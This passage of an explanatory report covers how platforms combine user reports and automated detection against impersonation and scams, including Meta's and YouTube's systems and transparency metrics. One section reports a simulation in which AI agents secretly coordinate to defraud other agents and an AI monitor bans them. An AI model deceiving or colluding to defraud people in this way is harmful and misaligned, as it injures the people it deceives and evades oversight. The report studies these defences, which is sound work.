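The discussions helped most when at least four people gave reasons. The majority was right on 85% of those 27 posts, while individual comments that gave reasons were right 66% of the time. Most commenters argued from appearance, such as odd hands or lighting. Only 4% traced the item to its source, yet 21% of the bot's summaries mentioned such evidence. Apparently, one person who finds the original can settle a question that dozens of people can't settle from appearance.

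These results are hard to apply to an ordinary feed. Forum members enjoy these puzzles and know the item may be fake, whereas most people scrolling through Facebook aren't looking for fakes. On the other hand, submitters choose difficult items. Only 37% of submitters gave the bot an answer, and later commenters could copy earlier ones. The challenges with confirmed answers also included almost no posts that submitters categorised as deepfakes.

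The forum's false alarms matter for reporting because real items far outnumber AI-generated ones in most places. If the same people judged a feed in which 5% of the items were AI-generated, only about 11% of the items they called AI would actually be AI-generated. Encouraging users to report anything that looks artificial could therefore fill the queue with mistaken reports, as well as correct reports of AI content that impersonates nobody.

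The person shown in a fake can tell that it is fake, however good it is. But convincing media can make their denials harder to believe. One of Kelley and colleagues' harassment experts described the "liar's dividend", which lets someone dismiss a genuine recording as a deepfake. A politician could report a real video as a deepfake and ask for its removal. The platform would then need other evidence, such as the original file or another recording of the event.

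Among automated detection methods, generative AI weakens AI-media detectors far more than face matching. Meta reports that its detection systems contributed to a fall of more than 80% in user reports about the most frequently impersonated celebrities. However, it also saw fraudsters move from global celebrities to local doctors, military personnel, humanitarian workers and financial advisers, whose identities are harder for victims to check. Reports about celebrities don't cover these new targets, so total harm may have fallen by much less than 80%.

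### Endless variation

Platforms can remove many copies of a fake after finding one, if the copies are similar enough. AI makes it easy to give each copy a different face, background and text. This weakens fingerprint matching, so each user report leads to fewer removals.

Suppose an advertisement would get 10,000 views and one viewer in 500 reports it. If the platform removes every copy after the first report, the advertisement gets only about 500 views, so the platform prevents 95% of them. Now suppose the fraudster runs 100 versions that would get 100 views each, and the platform removes only the version that was reported. The chance that anyone reports a particular version is 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰, or 18%. On average, 82 of the versions are never reported, and the platform prevents only about 9% of the views even though it acts on every report immediately.

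Child safety shows this change most clearly because its defences depend so heavily on matching. For years, an estimated several hundred thousand abuse images circulated repeatedly, and platforms could recognise them by their fingerprints. Kelley and colleagues conclude that generated images may overwhelm this system, because attackers can produce unlimited new images that are not on the list of known ones.

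Software that sorts reports by grouping duplicates is less useful when the images differ. In 2023, the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which collects reports of child sexual abuse images, received a million reports in a day for the first time. One viral meme caused the surge, and staff could manage it only because software grouped the duplicates. A million different AI-generated images would have been much harder to group.

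Fakes that look different may still share something the fraudster can't easily change. The posts in the 500,000-account network contained coded strings, which Meta believes the operators used to track their campaigns. These strings connected posts whose pictures had little in common. A shared link destination can also connect fake advertisements, since 100 versions of an advertisement often need to send victims to the same place.

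Fraudsters can also vary the web domains they send people to. In Taiwan, Meta blocked more than 10,000 domains that imitated the parcel-delivery pages of well-known convenience stores. Whenever Meta blocked one, the operators registered a slightly different name. Meta responded by comparing newly registered domains with patterns associated with the imitated brands, and identified some before anyone had used them on its platforms. This worked because a domain that imitates a brand has to resemble the brand's name. But Meta warns that criminals increasingly use AI to generate lookalike domains faster than defences based on known addresses can keep up.

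### Automated conversation in many languages

A fraudster who types every message can deceive only as many people as they have time to talk to. With AI, according to Kelley and colleagues, one person can oversee many chatbots that each conduct a romance scam. A scam expert in the study said that a single prompt can produce disinformation in ten languages. Criminals already use some of these abilities. The Nation's *Cambodian scammers use AI to deceive victims across Asia-Pacific region* (2025) describes networks, investigated by Meta, that used AI to write job scams in several languages and tailor messages to their victims. The scammers often posed as government officials and police.

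AI can also improve an impersonation that a person has already written. Meta found someone using Meta's AI model to edit fake Meta security alerts. The user asked the model to remove emojis to make the alerts look more professional, and to add details of the victim's device and location.

Only the victim can report a private conversation, and fluent AI-written messages give victims fewer reasons to become suspicious. Automated detection also has more trouble linking accounts by their wording when fraudsters no longer repeat scripts. The platform can still count how many strangers an account contacts, but fraudsters can spread their conversations across many accounts, more easily when accounts are cheap.

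Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Agents Collude Online*, simulated AI agents running such frauds together. They built a small social network with 100 agents playing ordinary users and 10 trying to defraud them. The agents could post, comment, and send private messages, and a recommendation system chose which posts each one saw. The posts covered 28 kinds of fraud, including fake investments and charities.

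When the fraudulent agents, which ran on the model DeepSeek-R1, could secretly share information and plan together, they defrauded 41% of the ordinary users, compared with 17% when they could not. Their success rate in private chats also rose from 11% to 60% when the researchers raised the limit on conversations from five rounds to 40.

The researchers then tested three defences, using fraudulent agents that ran on the weaker DeepSeek-V3:

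| Defence | Ordinary users defrauded, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings on fraudulent posts and in private chats | 15% | 10% |
| An AI monitor that bans suspicious accounts | 15% | 3% |
| All ordinary users warn one another | 15% | 2% |

In one experiment, a monitor that worked like proactive detection caught 74.5% of the fraudulent agents without banning any ordinary users. It looked only at public activity, such as posts and comments. The researchers had given fraudulent agents and ordinary users the same frequency of activity, so the monitor couldn't just look for unusually busy accounts. Warnings between users resemble user reports, except that users tell each other rather than the platform. They did at least as well as the monitor, and were nearly as effective when only half of the users took part. Other warnings worked less well, and the fraudulent agents' success rate in private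 chats rose from 46% to 50%.

However, the ordinary users in this experiment were AI agents, not people. They ran on a fairly weak language model, and when the researchers replaced it with a stronger one, the share defrauded fell from 11% to 1%. The experiment also had one fraudster for every ten users, which is unusually high. With one for every 50, the fraudsters defrauded only 1.4% of users.

The monitor's perfect precision in the simulation is weak evidence that it could safely ban fraudulent agents on a large platform. If it wrongly banned 1% of ordinary users on average, it would still have a 37% chance of banning none of 100. With that error rate and one fraudster per 1,000 accounts, only about 7% of its bans would be correct. The simulation is better evidence that agents can coordinate a fraud.

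### Meta's case for detecting behaviour

Meta's answer to all four changes is to rely less on what content looks like and more on behaviour and technical signals, which it argues can catch fraudsters however convincing their AI-generated content is. A perfect fake photograph doesn't hide that one device controls hundreds of accounts or that they all send people to the same payment page. The 500,000-account network supports this argument, because Meta could link the accounts through their devices and coded strings.

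Meta's largest example of prepared accounts fits the argument less well. It disabled more than 575,000 Facebook accounts created in bursts, mostly in Pakistan, and left almost unused. Meta thinks the operators were letting the accounts age so they would look more legitimate when used for scams. The accounts did so little that they produced none of the behaviour ordinary classifiers examine.

Meta found the dormant accounts partly through their names. A program seems to have strung together Hindi characters without regard for how the language works, so nobody could pronounce the results. Meta compares one name to calling a person "SSSSS KKKKK". The accounts' registration details also differed from those of ordinary accounts. This was a clever way to find them, but the next operator may avoid the mistake by using a language model to generate believable Hindi names cheaply.

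In other cases, neither approach works well by itself. About 5,000 Instagram accounts, mainly run from Uganda, posed as charities and animal rescuers. They spread distressing videos without depending on followers or direct messages, so they left little of the connection data that Meta usually uses for detection. Donors expected nothing in return, and many never realised they had been defrauded, so they had no reason to report it. Meta now looks for combinations of donation requests, outside payment links and signs of coordination.

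Some discoveries began with outsiders. An American centre that fights fraud against older people gave Meta email addresses that led it to more than 2,000 accounts promoting fake investments and impersonating money transfer services and religious figures. *3.6m 'shell pages' on Facebook, Instagram found primed for scams* (Sun, 2026) reports that Meta's work with Singapore's police led it to act against 3.64 million dormant "shell pages" in July 2026, more than six times the number of accounts in the Pakistani network. Meta might have found some of these pages without help, but the case suggests that its own systems had missed many pages prepared for scams.

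Meta's examples are also a biased sample, because the company can describe only the networks it caught, which left some trace that its systems or investigators could use. The 575,000 accounts are only about 0.05% of the fake accounts that Meta acted on in the last quarter of 2025. Two months after Meta's report, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue published its findings on the widely seen advertisements for fake gun permits, which often targeted older people and veterans.

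Behaviour such as unusual speed may also become weaker evidence of fraud as more honest people let AI tools act for them. A platform that keeps its old threshold would then suspend more honest users. Meta's mistaken suspension of No Kings already involved an AI tool.

Meta says that the defenders' advantage is "real, but likely not indefinite". It expects trouble from AI agents that can plan, carry out many steps and adapt to feedback, although by August 2026 it hadn't seen criminals use them at scale. Such agents could learn which accounts avoid removal and copy their behaviour. They would still need devices and ways to receive money, so evidence of shared infrastructure will probably remain useful for longer than evidence of robotic behaviour.

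### What defenders gain

Platforms can use generative AI too, and its greatest benefit for reporting may be that software can read every complaint. Suppose a language model costs one cent per report, which is another invented number. Reading the 100,000 valid scam reports that Meta's users were filing each week in 2023 would cost $1,000 a week. If Meta also read nine invalid reports for every valid one, the cost would be $10,000 a week. A shortage of reviewers would then no longer explain why nobody read a report, though it might still explain why nobody investigated a difficult one.

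Meta tested more advanced AI systems for enforcing its content rules in 2025 and began deploying them in 2026, according to its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). If these systems make decisions within minutes, they could reduce the time a cheap account has to make money. They can't shorten the wait for the first user report, so fast review helps most with fakes that people still recognise.

A language model can also consider more context than a classifier trained for one rule. It could have compared the councillor's report with all of Meta's rules instead of only the one she named. The harassment experts in Kelley and colleagues' study hoped AI would help with languages for which platforms have few human moderators. Some also expected it to handle subtle cases eventually, while others thought coded language would still need human review.

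The experts disagreed about how to divide the work between software and people. Many wanted software to handle the easy decisions, which would spare people the worst material and leave more time for hard cases. But one moderator pointed out that easy cases help train new staff. Another expert feared that managers would see software cheaply removing the most obvious abuse while people spent their time on ambiguous posts, and decide they no longer needed the people. Such staff cuts would probably be especially harmful for impersonation, because many of its cases are ambiguous.

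AI can also speed up investigations. Meta says that image-interpreting software let its investigators find violating content from dangerous organisations about ten times faster. Similar software could help investigators recognise the same invented charity across hundreds of accounts, even when each used different pictures. Kelley and colleagues also suggest using AI to produce examples for training classifiers, which could help with new kinds of fraud for which platforms have few real examples.

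AI can help people before they report anything. Sago is a free chatbot run by Mythos Labs, built on Meta's Llama model and available in more than 40 languages. Users in Southeast Asia can forward it a suspicious message through WhatsApp or Messenger and ask whether it is a scam. This avoids one of the problems with encryption, because the recipient chooses to share the message. Meta gives no accuracy figures for Sago. Mythos Labs doesn't share user data with Meta, so a warning may protect the user while the fraudster's account stays up, unless the user also reports it to the platform.

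An AI assistant could also make reporting easier. A participant in Kelley and colleagues' study imagined a bot that would comfort victims of harassment and guide them through the complaint procedures of several platforms. Such a tool could have suggested a better ground for the councillor's report and helped the Canadian recruiter's friends explain how they knew someone else was using her account.

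Dishonest reporters could use the same help. A language model could write as many false complaints as the Vietnamese network's members filed, each in different words and with a plausible story. Kelley and colleagues don't list AI-written false reports among the threats their participants described, but the risk is foreseeable. If dishonest reporters do use AI this way, platforms won't be able to identify organised complaints by their repeated wording and will need other evidence, such as whether the reporters share devices or have any real connection to the person they claim to defend.

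## Systems that combine reports with detection

Large platforms usually combine user reports and automated detection in one system. A report can raise an account's risk score, a match found by software can prompt someone to complain, and a confirmed complaint can start a search for similar items. In each case, one method gives the other information it lacks but can also pass on its errors.

### A report as evidence

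Suppose a classifier gives a new account a 60% probability of being an impersonator. Converting this score into odds makes it easier to combine with a user's report. The odds are the probability that the account is an impersonator divided by the probability that it isn't, which here is 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5.

Now suppose that users report impersonators 20 times as often as honest accounts. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, multiplies the odds by that ratio:

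new odds = old odds × (share of impersonators reported / share of honest accounts reported)

One report therefore raises the odds to 1.5 × 20 = 30, a probability of 30/31 (about 97%). Under a rule like Meta's, which requires 95% certainty for a ban, the score alone would not have been enough.

The same report means much less when the account looked innocent beforehand, and the result also depends heavily on the ratio:

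| Score before any report | After one report, ratio 20 | After one report, ratio 4 | After three reports, each counted at ratio 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 17% | 4% | 99% |
| 20% | 83% | 50% | over 99.9% |
| 60% | 97% | 86% | over 99.9% |

False reports lower the ratio. If users report 2% of impersonators and 0.1% of honest accounts, the ratio is 20. If organised groups then report another 0.4% of honest accounts, it falls to 4, and an account that scored 60% before a report is only 86% likely to be an impersonator after one. A platform that kept using the old ratio would expect to be wrong about 3% of such accounts but would actually be wrong about 14%.

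The last column shows a worse problem, because multiplying by 20 for each report is correct only if the reporters decided independently. Three members of the Vietnamese network that reported its critics as impostors could have pushed an account with a score of 1% past the ban threshold. Platforms should therefore count reports from connected accounts as roughly one report and give more weight to people whose earlier reports proved correct.

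Reports can also duplicate evidence the classifier has already used. The name Mark Zuckerberg on the Indiana lawyer's page probably raises the page's score and leads strangers to report it. A platform that treats the score and the reports as independent evidence counts the name twice, and will be far too confident that the page is an impersonation.

A lack of reports is very weak evidence that an account is honest. If users report only 2% of impersonators, an account with a 60% chance of being an impersonator still has a 59.5% chance after no one reports it.

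### Software finds the video and the person decides

YouTube's likeness detection searches for AI-generated videos of people who have signed up for it. Creators could already ask YouTube to remove AI fakes of themselves, but they had to find the videos first. Amjad Hanif, YouTube's vice president of creator products, said the new technology would "scale that protection", according to Axios' *YouTube expands likeness detection to all creators* (2025).

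To enrol, people must send YouTube a government-issued identity document and a short selfie video, and verification can take up to five days. Software then makes a template of the face from the selfie and videos the person has uploaded. YouTube says the identity check prevents abuse. Without it, a stalker could enrol someone else's face and receive a list of new videos showing that person.

YouTube's software scans each new upload once for enrolled faces and doesn't search older videos. Meta's face matching examines only advertisements that other classifiers have already flagged. On YouTube, matches appear in a list that the enrolled person can filter by number of views. The person can request removal under YouTube's privacy rules, file a copyright complaint if the video reuses their own footage, or archive the match and leave the video up.

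A removal request goes to YouTube's reviewers, who may see a screenshot from the selfie video to help them identify the person. According to PPC Land (2026), they consider whether the video is synthetic and realistic, whether the uploader disclosed that it is synthetic, and whether it is parody. They also consider whether it shows a public figure in a sensitive situation, such as committing a crime or endorsing a product. YouTube's *Expanding likeness detection to civic leaders and journalists* warns that detection "does not guarantee removal".

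A match can also lead to a "likeness claim", which can block a video completely. The uploader can dispute the claim on the grounds that the person gave explicit consent, that the video is parody, satire or in the public interest, that it isn't AI-made or altered, or that the person doesn't appear in it (Rijo, 2026, *YouTube adds 4 dispute categories for AI likeness claims that block videos*). YouTube hasn't disclosed what share of disputes succeed. A claim does not give the channel a strike (Rijo, 2026, *Likeness detection*), which limits the harm of a mistaken claim to an honest uploader but also reduces the penalty for a persistent impersonator.

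This arrangement handles consent better than software alone could, because the person shown can say whether they agreed and an uploader with a contract can produce it. If the marketing company that licensed the Korean actor Simon Lee's face had posted its videos on YouTube, it could have disputed his claim by arguing that he had consented. The dispute would have settled whether Lee had authorised the use of his face, but not whether viewers took him for a doctor.

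Reviewing capacity also grows with enrollment, because each enrolled person checks only their own matches. Suppose that uploads contain a million faces a day and that the software wrongly matches a given face to a given template once in a billion comparisons. Each enrolled person would see one false match every 1,000 days. But if a million people enrolled, there would be 1,000 false matches a day, and an uploader could lose a video if someone mistakenly filed a claim over one of those matches.

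### Who can use it, and how few removals they request

YouTube developed its likeness detection tool with Creative Artists Agency, which represents actors and athletes. In October 2025 it opened the tool to creators in its Partner Program, which lets channels earn money. In March 2026 it added a pilot group of government officials, political candidates and journalists, without naming them. In April it extended access to celebrities and their agencies, even if they have no YouTube channel (YouTube, *Expanding likeness detection to the entertainment industry*, 2026). In May it began opening the tool to everyone aged 18 or over (Android Authority, *YouTube will now help you catch AI clones of yourself*, 2026), although the tool is still experimental and unavailable in some countries.

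The last extension matters most for private people. Face matching that covers only celebrities encourages fraudsters to impersonate people such as local doctors instead, and those people can now enrol too. But they have to know about the tool and be willing to give Google an identity document and a record of their face, which YouTube can keep for up to three years after they last sign in.

In March 2026 YouTube said that creators had asked it to remove relatively few of the videos the tool found. Hanif said most of these videos were "fairly benign" or even helped the creators' business, according to Axios' *YouTube expands deepfake detection tool to politicians and journalists*. Net Influencer reports that YouTube acknowledged that officials and journalists might have a different experience.

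Hanif's explanation is plausible, because fans make many harmless videos of creators they like, and some may bring a creator new viewers. But there are other possible explanations. The list can include genuine footage, such as clips of a creator's own videos on other channels, which YouTube can't remove under the privacy rules. Creators may also ignore the list or expect YouTube to refuse. And if the software missed the most harmful fakes, they wouldn't have been in the list.

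YouTube hasn't published the number of matches, requests or removals, so its statement isn't enough to tell which of these explanations is right. The statement also predates the extensions to entertainers and the general public. At least some of the fakes were harmful, since PPC Land's *YouTube's AI face shield now covers every creator 18 and over* reports that in January 2026 deepfakes of a financial creator promoted scams on the site and YouTube was slow to remove them.

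YouTube asks people enrolled in its detection tool to report any fakes the tool overlooked, and it could use these reports to estimate how many fakes the tool misses. Suppose enrolled people come across 50 fakes on their own. If the tool had already listed 40 of them, it probably finds about 80% of fakes, but if it had listed only ten, the share is closer to 20%. The estimate is imperfect because the fakes people come across are probably the most popular ones, but neither reports nor detection could provide it alone.

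### From faces to voices

Until late 2026 the tool matched only faces, and anyone who found a clone of their voice had to file an ordinary privacy complaint. On 4 December 2026 YouTube began offering musicians a tool that scans for AI-generated imitations of their singing voices (Diab, 2026, *How we're protecting and rewarding artists as AI changes music*). Artists can request removal of an imitation or leave it up.

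The plans for speaking voices are more modest. YouTube said in September that it would add them to likeness detection later in 2026 to make matches more accurate (Stout, *Made on YouTube 2026*). *YouTube adds voice to likeness detection as platform expands AI impersonation protections* (Macdonald, 2026) also describes voice as an additional layer. A voice could help confirm an uncertain face match, but the tool might still miss a cloned voice played over unrelated pictures.

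YouTube may eventually let people earn money from the matches, as copyright owners do through Content ID, its system for finding copies of their music and videos. *YouTube cracks down on AI-generated music* (Flynn, 2026) reports that musicians can't do this yet with the new tool. Payment would give people more reason to check their matches, but also a reason to leave up a fake that misleads viewers. YouTube asks only the person shown what should happen to the video, and their interests may differ from the audience's.

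### From one notice to many copies

Once a reviewer confirms that a reported item is fake, the platform can use software to find others like it. The software records the item's distinguishing features, such as the fingerprint of its pictures, its wording, the face it shows, the page it links to and the account that paid for it. It then checks existing content and new uploads for the same features.

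Suppose a picture's fingerprint is 256 ones and zeros. Two unrelated pictures will differ in about half of these, while a picture and its resized copy may differ in only five. The platform could treat pictures that differ in up to ten as copies and send those that differ in 11 to 30 to a reviewer. AI-generated variants can evade this comparison, so the search also has to use features that are harder to change, such as the payment page.

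Even an incomplete search can prevent most of the views. In the earlier example of an advertisement with 100 versions, removing only the reported ones prevented about 9% of the views. If all the versions were running at the same time and the first report instead led to a search that found 80% of the others, the platform would prevent about 76%. Against fraudsters who replace their advertisements every few hours, checking new uploads matters more than searching existing ones, because most of the copies don't exist yet when the report arrives.

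If a platform does not search for copies of a reported item, even an identical copy can stay up. The original post of the fake Ronaldo video stayed up after Meta disabled the advertisement. Laws differ on whether a platform must look for similar items after a notice, but in this case the copy was easy to find.

A search for copies also repeats any mistake in the original decision. If a reviewer wrongly confirms a false complaint, the software may remove every copy of an honest video. Even when the decision is correct, the software may also remove warnings that show the same material, like those in the Which? Scam Alerts group. The platform can reasonably remove an identical advertisement from a linked account automatically, but a person should review the same picture when it appears in a news report or a warning.

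### Vetted reporters, banks and police

An expert's report can justify stronger action than an ordinary user's because experts make fewer mistakes. To raise an account's score from 1% to 95%, a single report would need a likelihood ratio of about 1,900. Ordinary users are far less reliable than that, but an organisation that investigates each account before reporting it might be reliable enough. The platform can estimate the ratio from the organisation's record and lower it if the quality of its reports declines.

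Expert reports can also start an investigation of a whole network. An investigator begins with the reported account, finds others that share its device, payment card or web address, and repeats the process with those. A short outside list, such as the email addresses that an American anti-fraud centre gave Meta, can therefore lead to the removal of many accounts.

The evidence against an account gets weaker with each link between it and a known fraudster. If 90% of the accounts linked directly to any fraudulent account are also fraudulent, only about 73% of the accounts three links away from a known fraudster are. Some links are innocent, such as an honest shop's link to a consultant with a record of fraud. Investigators can reduce these errors by requiring two unrelated links, such as a shared device and a shared payment page, before they act against an account.

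Banks can tell platforms where victims' money went, which platforms rarely know. Suppose ten customers lose money through advertisements that show different celebrities and lead to different websites, but all ten pay the same account. The bank can connect the cases even though nothing in the advertisements would, and if it gives the platform the website addresses, the platform can look for the advertisers behind them. The platform can also warn the bank about an account number that fraudsters are sending to victims, so that the bank can hold a payment that the platform cannot stop.

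Sharing more information also spreads mistakes further. If a platform wrongly suspects someone of fraud, that person may lose their bank account as well as their profile, and may not know which organisation made the error. Shared information can also be mistaken for independent confirmation. If a bank, the police and a consumer group all pass on the same tip, the platform has only one piece of evidence, and counting it as three is the same mistake that coordinated reporters exploit. Organisations can prevent this by recording where each tip came from.

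### Reports as training data

Classifiers need examples to train on, and platforms can get them from user reports at little expense. When a user reports an account and a reviewer confirms that it is an impersonator, engineers add it to the training data for the next version. That version can then learn to detect new tricks that users noticed first.

The disadvantage is that a classifier trained this way learns from what people report, and they report some kinds of impersonation much less often than others. Suppose a platform has 1,000 fake celebrities, of which users report 20%, and 1,000 fake charities, of which they report 1%. The training data will contain 200 fake celebrities and ten fake charities, so the classifier will probably become good at detecting the celebrities but remain poor at detecting the charities. The fake animal rescuers run from Uganda were like the charities in this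 example, because their donors often had no idea they had been defrauded.

Engineers can partly correct this by giving rarely reported kinds more weight. In the example, each reported celebrity impersonation would count five times and each reported charity impersonation 100 times, so that each kind represents 1,000 accounts. But engineers need to know how often people report each kind to set the weights, and ten charity examples may not show the variety of all 1,000 accounts. Weighting also can't help with a kind of fraud that nobody reports, because there are no examples to weight.

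When reviewers wrongly pass a fraud, their decision can also train the next classifier to accept similar ones, and Meta estimated in 2023 that it was mishandling almost all valid reports about fraudsters' messages. Successful false reports can instead train the classifier to treat the victims of false-reporting campaigns as impersonators.

The choices that enrolled people make on YouTube would be similarly misleading as training labels. Someone who archives a match may have decided that it shows real footage, or that it is an AI fake they don't mind. YouTube doesn't say whether it trains on these choices, but to learn much from them it would need to ask people why they archived a video.

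Detection has the same bias when it produces its own training data. If reviewers see only the accounts that the classifier flags, they can correct its false positives but not its false negatives. Platforms can correct both biases by reviewing some accounts that nobody has reported and no software has flagged. This takes a lot of reviewer time, because if one account in 1,000 is an impersonator, reviewing 10,000 random accounts will find only about ten. Platforms can find more impersonators per review by sampling more heavily from accounts whose scores fall just below the threshold, as long as they also review some chosen at random.

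### Dividing reviewers' time

All of these systems need human reviewers for difficult cases, and there are never enough reviewers. Splitting their time in fixed shares between user reports and machine-flagged items is simple but wasteful, since either queue may contain the more urgent case. It makes more sense to put everything in one queue, ranked by how much harm a minute of review is likely to prevent.

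The figures in this example are invented:

| Item | Chance that a review finds something to correct | Harm it would then prevent | Minutes needed | Expected harm prevented per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged advertisement, still running | 30% | $2,000 | 5 | $120 |
| Reported profile messaging strangers | 90% | $400 | 4 | $90 |
| Appeal against a suspension | 20% | $4,000 | 10 | $80 |
| Flagged dormant account | 60% | $100 | 3 | $20 |
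| Reported advertisement, almost finished | 95% | $20 | 2 | $9.50 |

The advertisement whose run is almost over ranks last, even though it is the most likely to be fake. But if confirming it usually led to a search that prevented another $1,000 of harm from copies, the value of reviewing it would rise to about $485 a minute, and reviewers should open it first. A platform that ignores this benefit will therefore spend too little time on reports of short-lived advertisements.

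The platform can skip review for accounts that score high enough to be suspended anyway, since a reviewer will rarely change the outcome and is more useful on other accounts. Reports are most useful for accounts with mid-range scores, where one more piece of evidence can settle the decision without a reviewer, provided the platform has checked that the reports are independent.

Two kinds of work need their own review time because they would always rank too low in the queue. One is reviewing the random sample, which prevents little immediate harm but helps reviewers find what the system is missing. The other is handling complaints from people shown in fakes, who may be severely harmed even when few people have seen the fake and nobody has lost money. A queue ordered by reach or financial loss would probably never have brought the Scottish councillor's video to a reviewer. A platform could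 instead guarantee that someone reads every such complaint within a couple of days, once it has confirmed that the person complaining is the person shown.

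## What platform transparency reports show and leave out

Outsiders can't see how a platform sorts user reports or sets its thresholds, so they mostly have to rely on transparency reports, in which a company publishes counts of what it removed and how it found it. Meta's figures are the most useful to examine because leaked documents contain some of its internal estimates from about the same time.

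### The proactive rate is not recall

In 2025 Meta removed more than 159 million scam advertisements, 92% of them before anyone reported them. The 92% is a proactive rate, which Meta's *Proactive rate* defines as the number of items the company found and acted on before a user reported them, divided by the number of all items it acted on. The rate therefore excludes scam advertisements that Meta never removed.

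Suppose that fraudsters run 100 scam advertisements. Software removes 46, user reports lead to the removal of four more, and 50 stay up. The proactive rate is 46/50, or 92%, but the software's recall is only 46%, and half of the scams remain. In general:

recall of detection = proactive rate × share of all scam advertisements removed

A proactive rate of 92% means that Meta's proactive detection caught 83% of all scam advertisements if Meta removed nine in ten of them, but 9% if it removed one in ten. Meta published the rate without an estimate of the share it removed.

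A platform can raise its proactive rate by neglecting user reports. In the example, suppose users had reported 20 of the 54 advertisements that the software missed, and the platform acted on only four. Acting on all 20 would have increased removals from 50 to 66 but lowered the proactive rate to 70%. Meta acknowledges that the rate might fall if user reporting improves. Its staff estimated in 2023 that it mishandled 96% of valid reports about fraudsters' messages. If it handled reports about advertisements similarly, that neglect partly explains its high proactive rate.

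More convincing fakes can also raise the proactive rate. Suppose software finds every fake that reaches 1,000 views, and the platform immediately removes any fake a user reports before then. If one viewer in 500 reports a crude fake and one in 5,000 reports a better one, the proactive rate rises from 14% to 82% as the fakes improve, although the software hasn't changed. The average fake then gets about 900 views before it is removed, up from 430.

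A platform's proactive rate also depends on how it assigns credit. If somebody reports a whole Facebook page and Meta's reviewers then remove posts from it, Meta counts those posts as found proactively unless somebody reported them individually. Notices from Debunk.org, the Lithuanian trusted flagger, led Meta to remove pages with an estimated 5.9 million advertisements in 2025. If Meta counted these as removed after a report, one organisation was responsible for almost half of the roughly 13 million advertisements in that category. If Meta counted them as proactive, the 92% includes removals prompted by outsiders. Alternatively, many of the advertisements may have already finished running and so not be included in the 159 million.

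Meta, then called Facebook, warned against relying on the proactive rate in 2021. It announced that its rate for hate speech had risen from 23.6% to over 97%, but added that the rate "doesn't tell us what we are missing" and called prevalence its most important metric (Facebook, 2021).

### What prevalence adds

Prevalence is the share of all content views that are of violating content. Facebook (2019) compared it to the concentration of a pollutant in the air. Its staff sample the content people see and label what violates the rules. Because prevalence is based on views, an advertisement with a million views counts far more than one that nobody saw.

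Meta's figures show that a platform can report a high proactive rate and still have many fake accounts. *Our Policies Against Scams and Fraud* gives a proactive rate of 99.90% for the 1.1 billion fake accounts Facebook removed in the last quarter of 2025, yet Meta estimated that about 5% of daily users were still fake. Both figures can be true if most of the removed accounts were crude automated sign-ups that Meta caught within minutes, and the 5% were accounts it had not caught.

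A wave of crude sign-ups also raises the proactive rate, even if detection hasn't improved. Suppose a platform removes 100 million fake accounts and finds 95 million of them before anyone reports them. If a spammer then creates another billion crude accounts and the platform catches them all immediately, the proactive rate rises from 95% to 99.5%, but the platform is no better at finding accounts that are hard to detect.

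Fake accounts are also not the same as impersonators. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* counts personal profiles that people set up for a business or a pet as fake accounts, even if those people mean no deception, whereas a hijacked account, such as the Canadian recruiter's, is a real account run by someone other than its owner.

Yearly totals are hard to interpret. PPC Land's *Facebook banned 3.5 billion fake accounts in 2025, VAB analysis finds* (2026) reports figures compiled by VAB, a trade body for video advertisers. The number of banned accounts fell from 5.8 billion in 2022 to 2.62 billion in 2023, rose to 4.33 billion in 2024 and fell again to 3.5 billion in 2025. A fall could mean that fraudsters tried to create fewer accounts, that Meta blocked more of them at sign-up, or that its detection got worse. VAB presents the totals as a sign of how large the problem is, but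 its members compete with Facebook for advertising money.

Prevalence estimates depend on how reviewers label the sampled content. In the third quarter of 2025 Meta reported a higher prevalence of nudity on Facebook and Instagram, largely because it had improved its reviewers' training, which changed how they labelled samples. An estimate for impersonation would depend even more on labelling and would miss the most convincing fakes, because a reviewer may take a good deepfake endorsement for a real one.

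Meta has also started using AI to measure prevalence, which could make the larger samples needed for rare violations affordable. If one view in 1,000 is of an impersonation, a sample of 10,000 views will contain only about ten, and chance alone will often change the estimate by a third. But if Meta uses similar models for detection and measurement, both will tend to miss the same fakes, and the estimate will be furthest below the true figure for the kinds of impersonation that the software detects worst.

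A good prevalence series can show whether a change worked. In its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) for the first half of 2026, Meta says it reduced the prevalence of nudity on Facebook from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08% by using language models to close gaps in enforcement. Meta gave no prevalence figure for the 159 million scam advertisements. It said in March 2026 that it was only beginning to share data on scams and that future reports would be more comprehensive.

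### One removal in ten

Meta began publishing figures on its mistakes in late 2025. Its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) states that the company incorrectly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of items people posted on Facebook and Instagram that quarter.

The 0.1% figure looks small because its denominator includes every holiday photograph and birthday greeting that no moderator or classifier had reason to question. If "hundreds of billions" means 300 billion, 0.1% is 300 million wrong removals in three months. A platform that removed one post in every 2,000, all of them wrongly, could truthfully say that it had removed only 0.05% of posts incorrectly.

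The figure also improves when a platform removes less content. Meta promised in January 2025 to allow more speech, and when it later announced that it was making fewer mistakes, Social Media Today raised this objection.

Precision, the share of removals that were correct, is the better measure, and Meta published it in the same report. It was more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram, so about one removal in ten was a mistake. At the end of the first half of 2026, it averaged around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram. Between those dates, a bug briefly more than doubled the number of false positives.

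These averages cover all rules, so the precision for impersonation could be much lower. Suppose 98% of removals are for spam and similar violations, with 92% precision, and 2% are for impersonation, with 40% precision. The overall precision would be 0.98 × 92% + 0.02 × 40%, or about 91%. Someone in the Indiana lawyer's position could not use that figure to estimate his own chances.

Precision can also rise because a platform acts only on the easiest cases. Meta said it had begun to use automated systems in a more targeted way, which probably improved precision and may also have reduced recall. Without a recall figure for the same rule and period, a reader can't tell whether the system got better at detection or only acted on fewer cases. Meta also reported that, in one test, new language models detected celebrity impersonation better than both its existing software and its human reviewers,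 but it didn't publish the scores.

### Fifteen billion showings a day

The leaked documents contain the kind of estimate that the published reports lack. According to Reuters articles that the Pulitzer Prizes reprinted, one document from December 2024 estimated that Meta showed its users 15 billion "higher risk" scam advertisements a day, meaning advertisements with clear signs of fraud. A presentation from the same month estimated that users also encountered 22 billion scam attempts a day that involved no paid advertising, such as fake classified listings and dating profiles.

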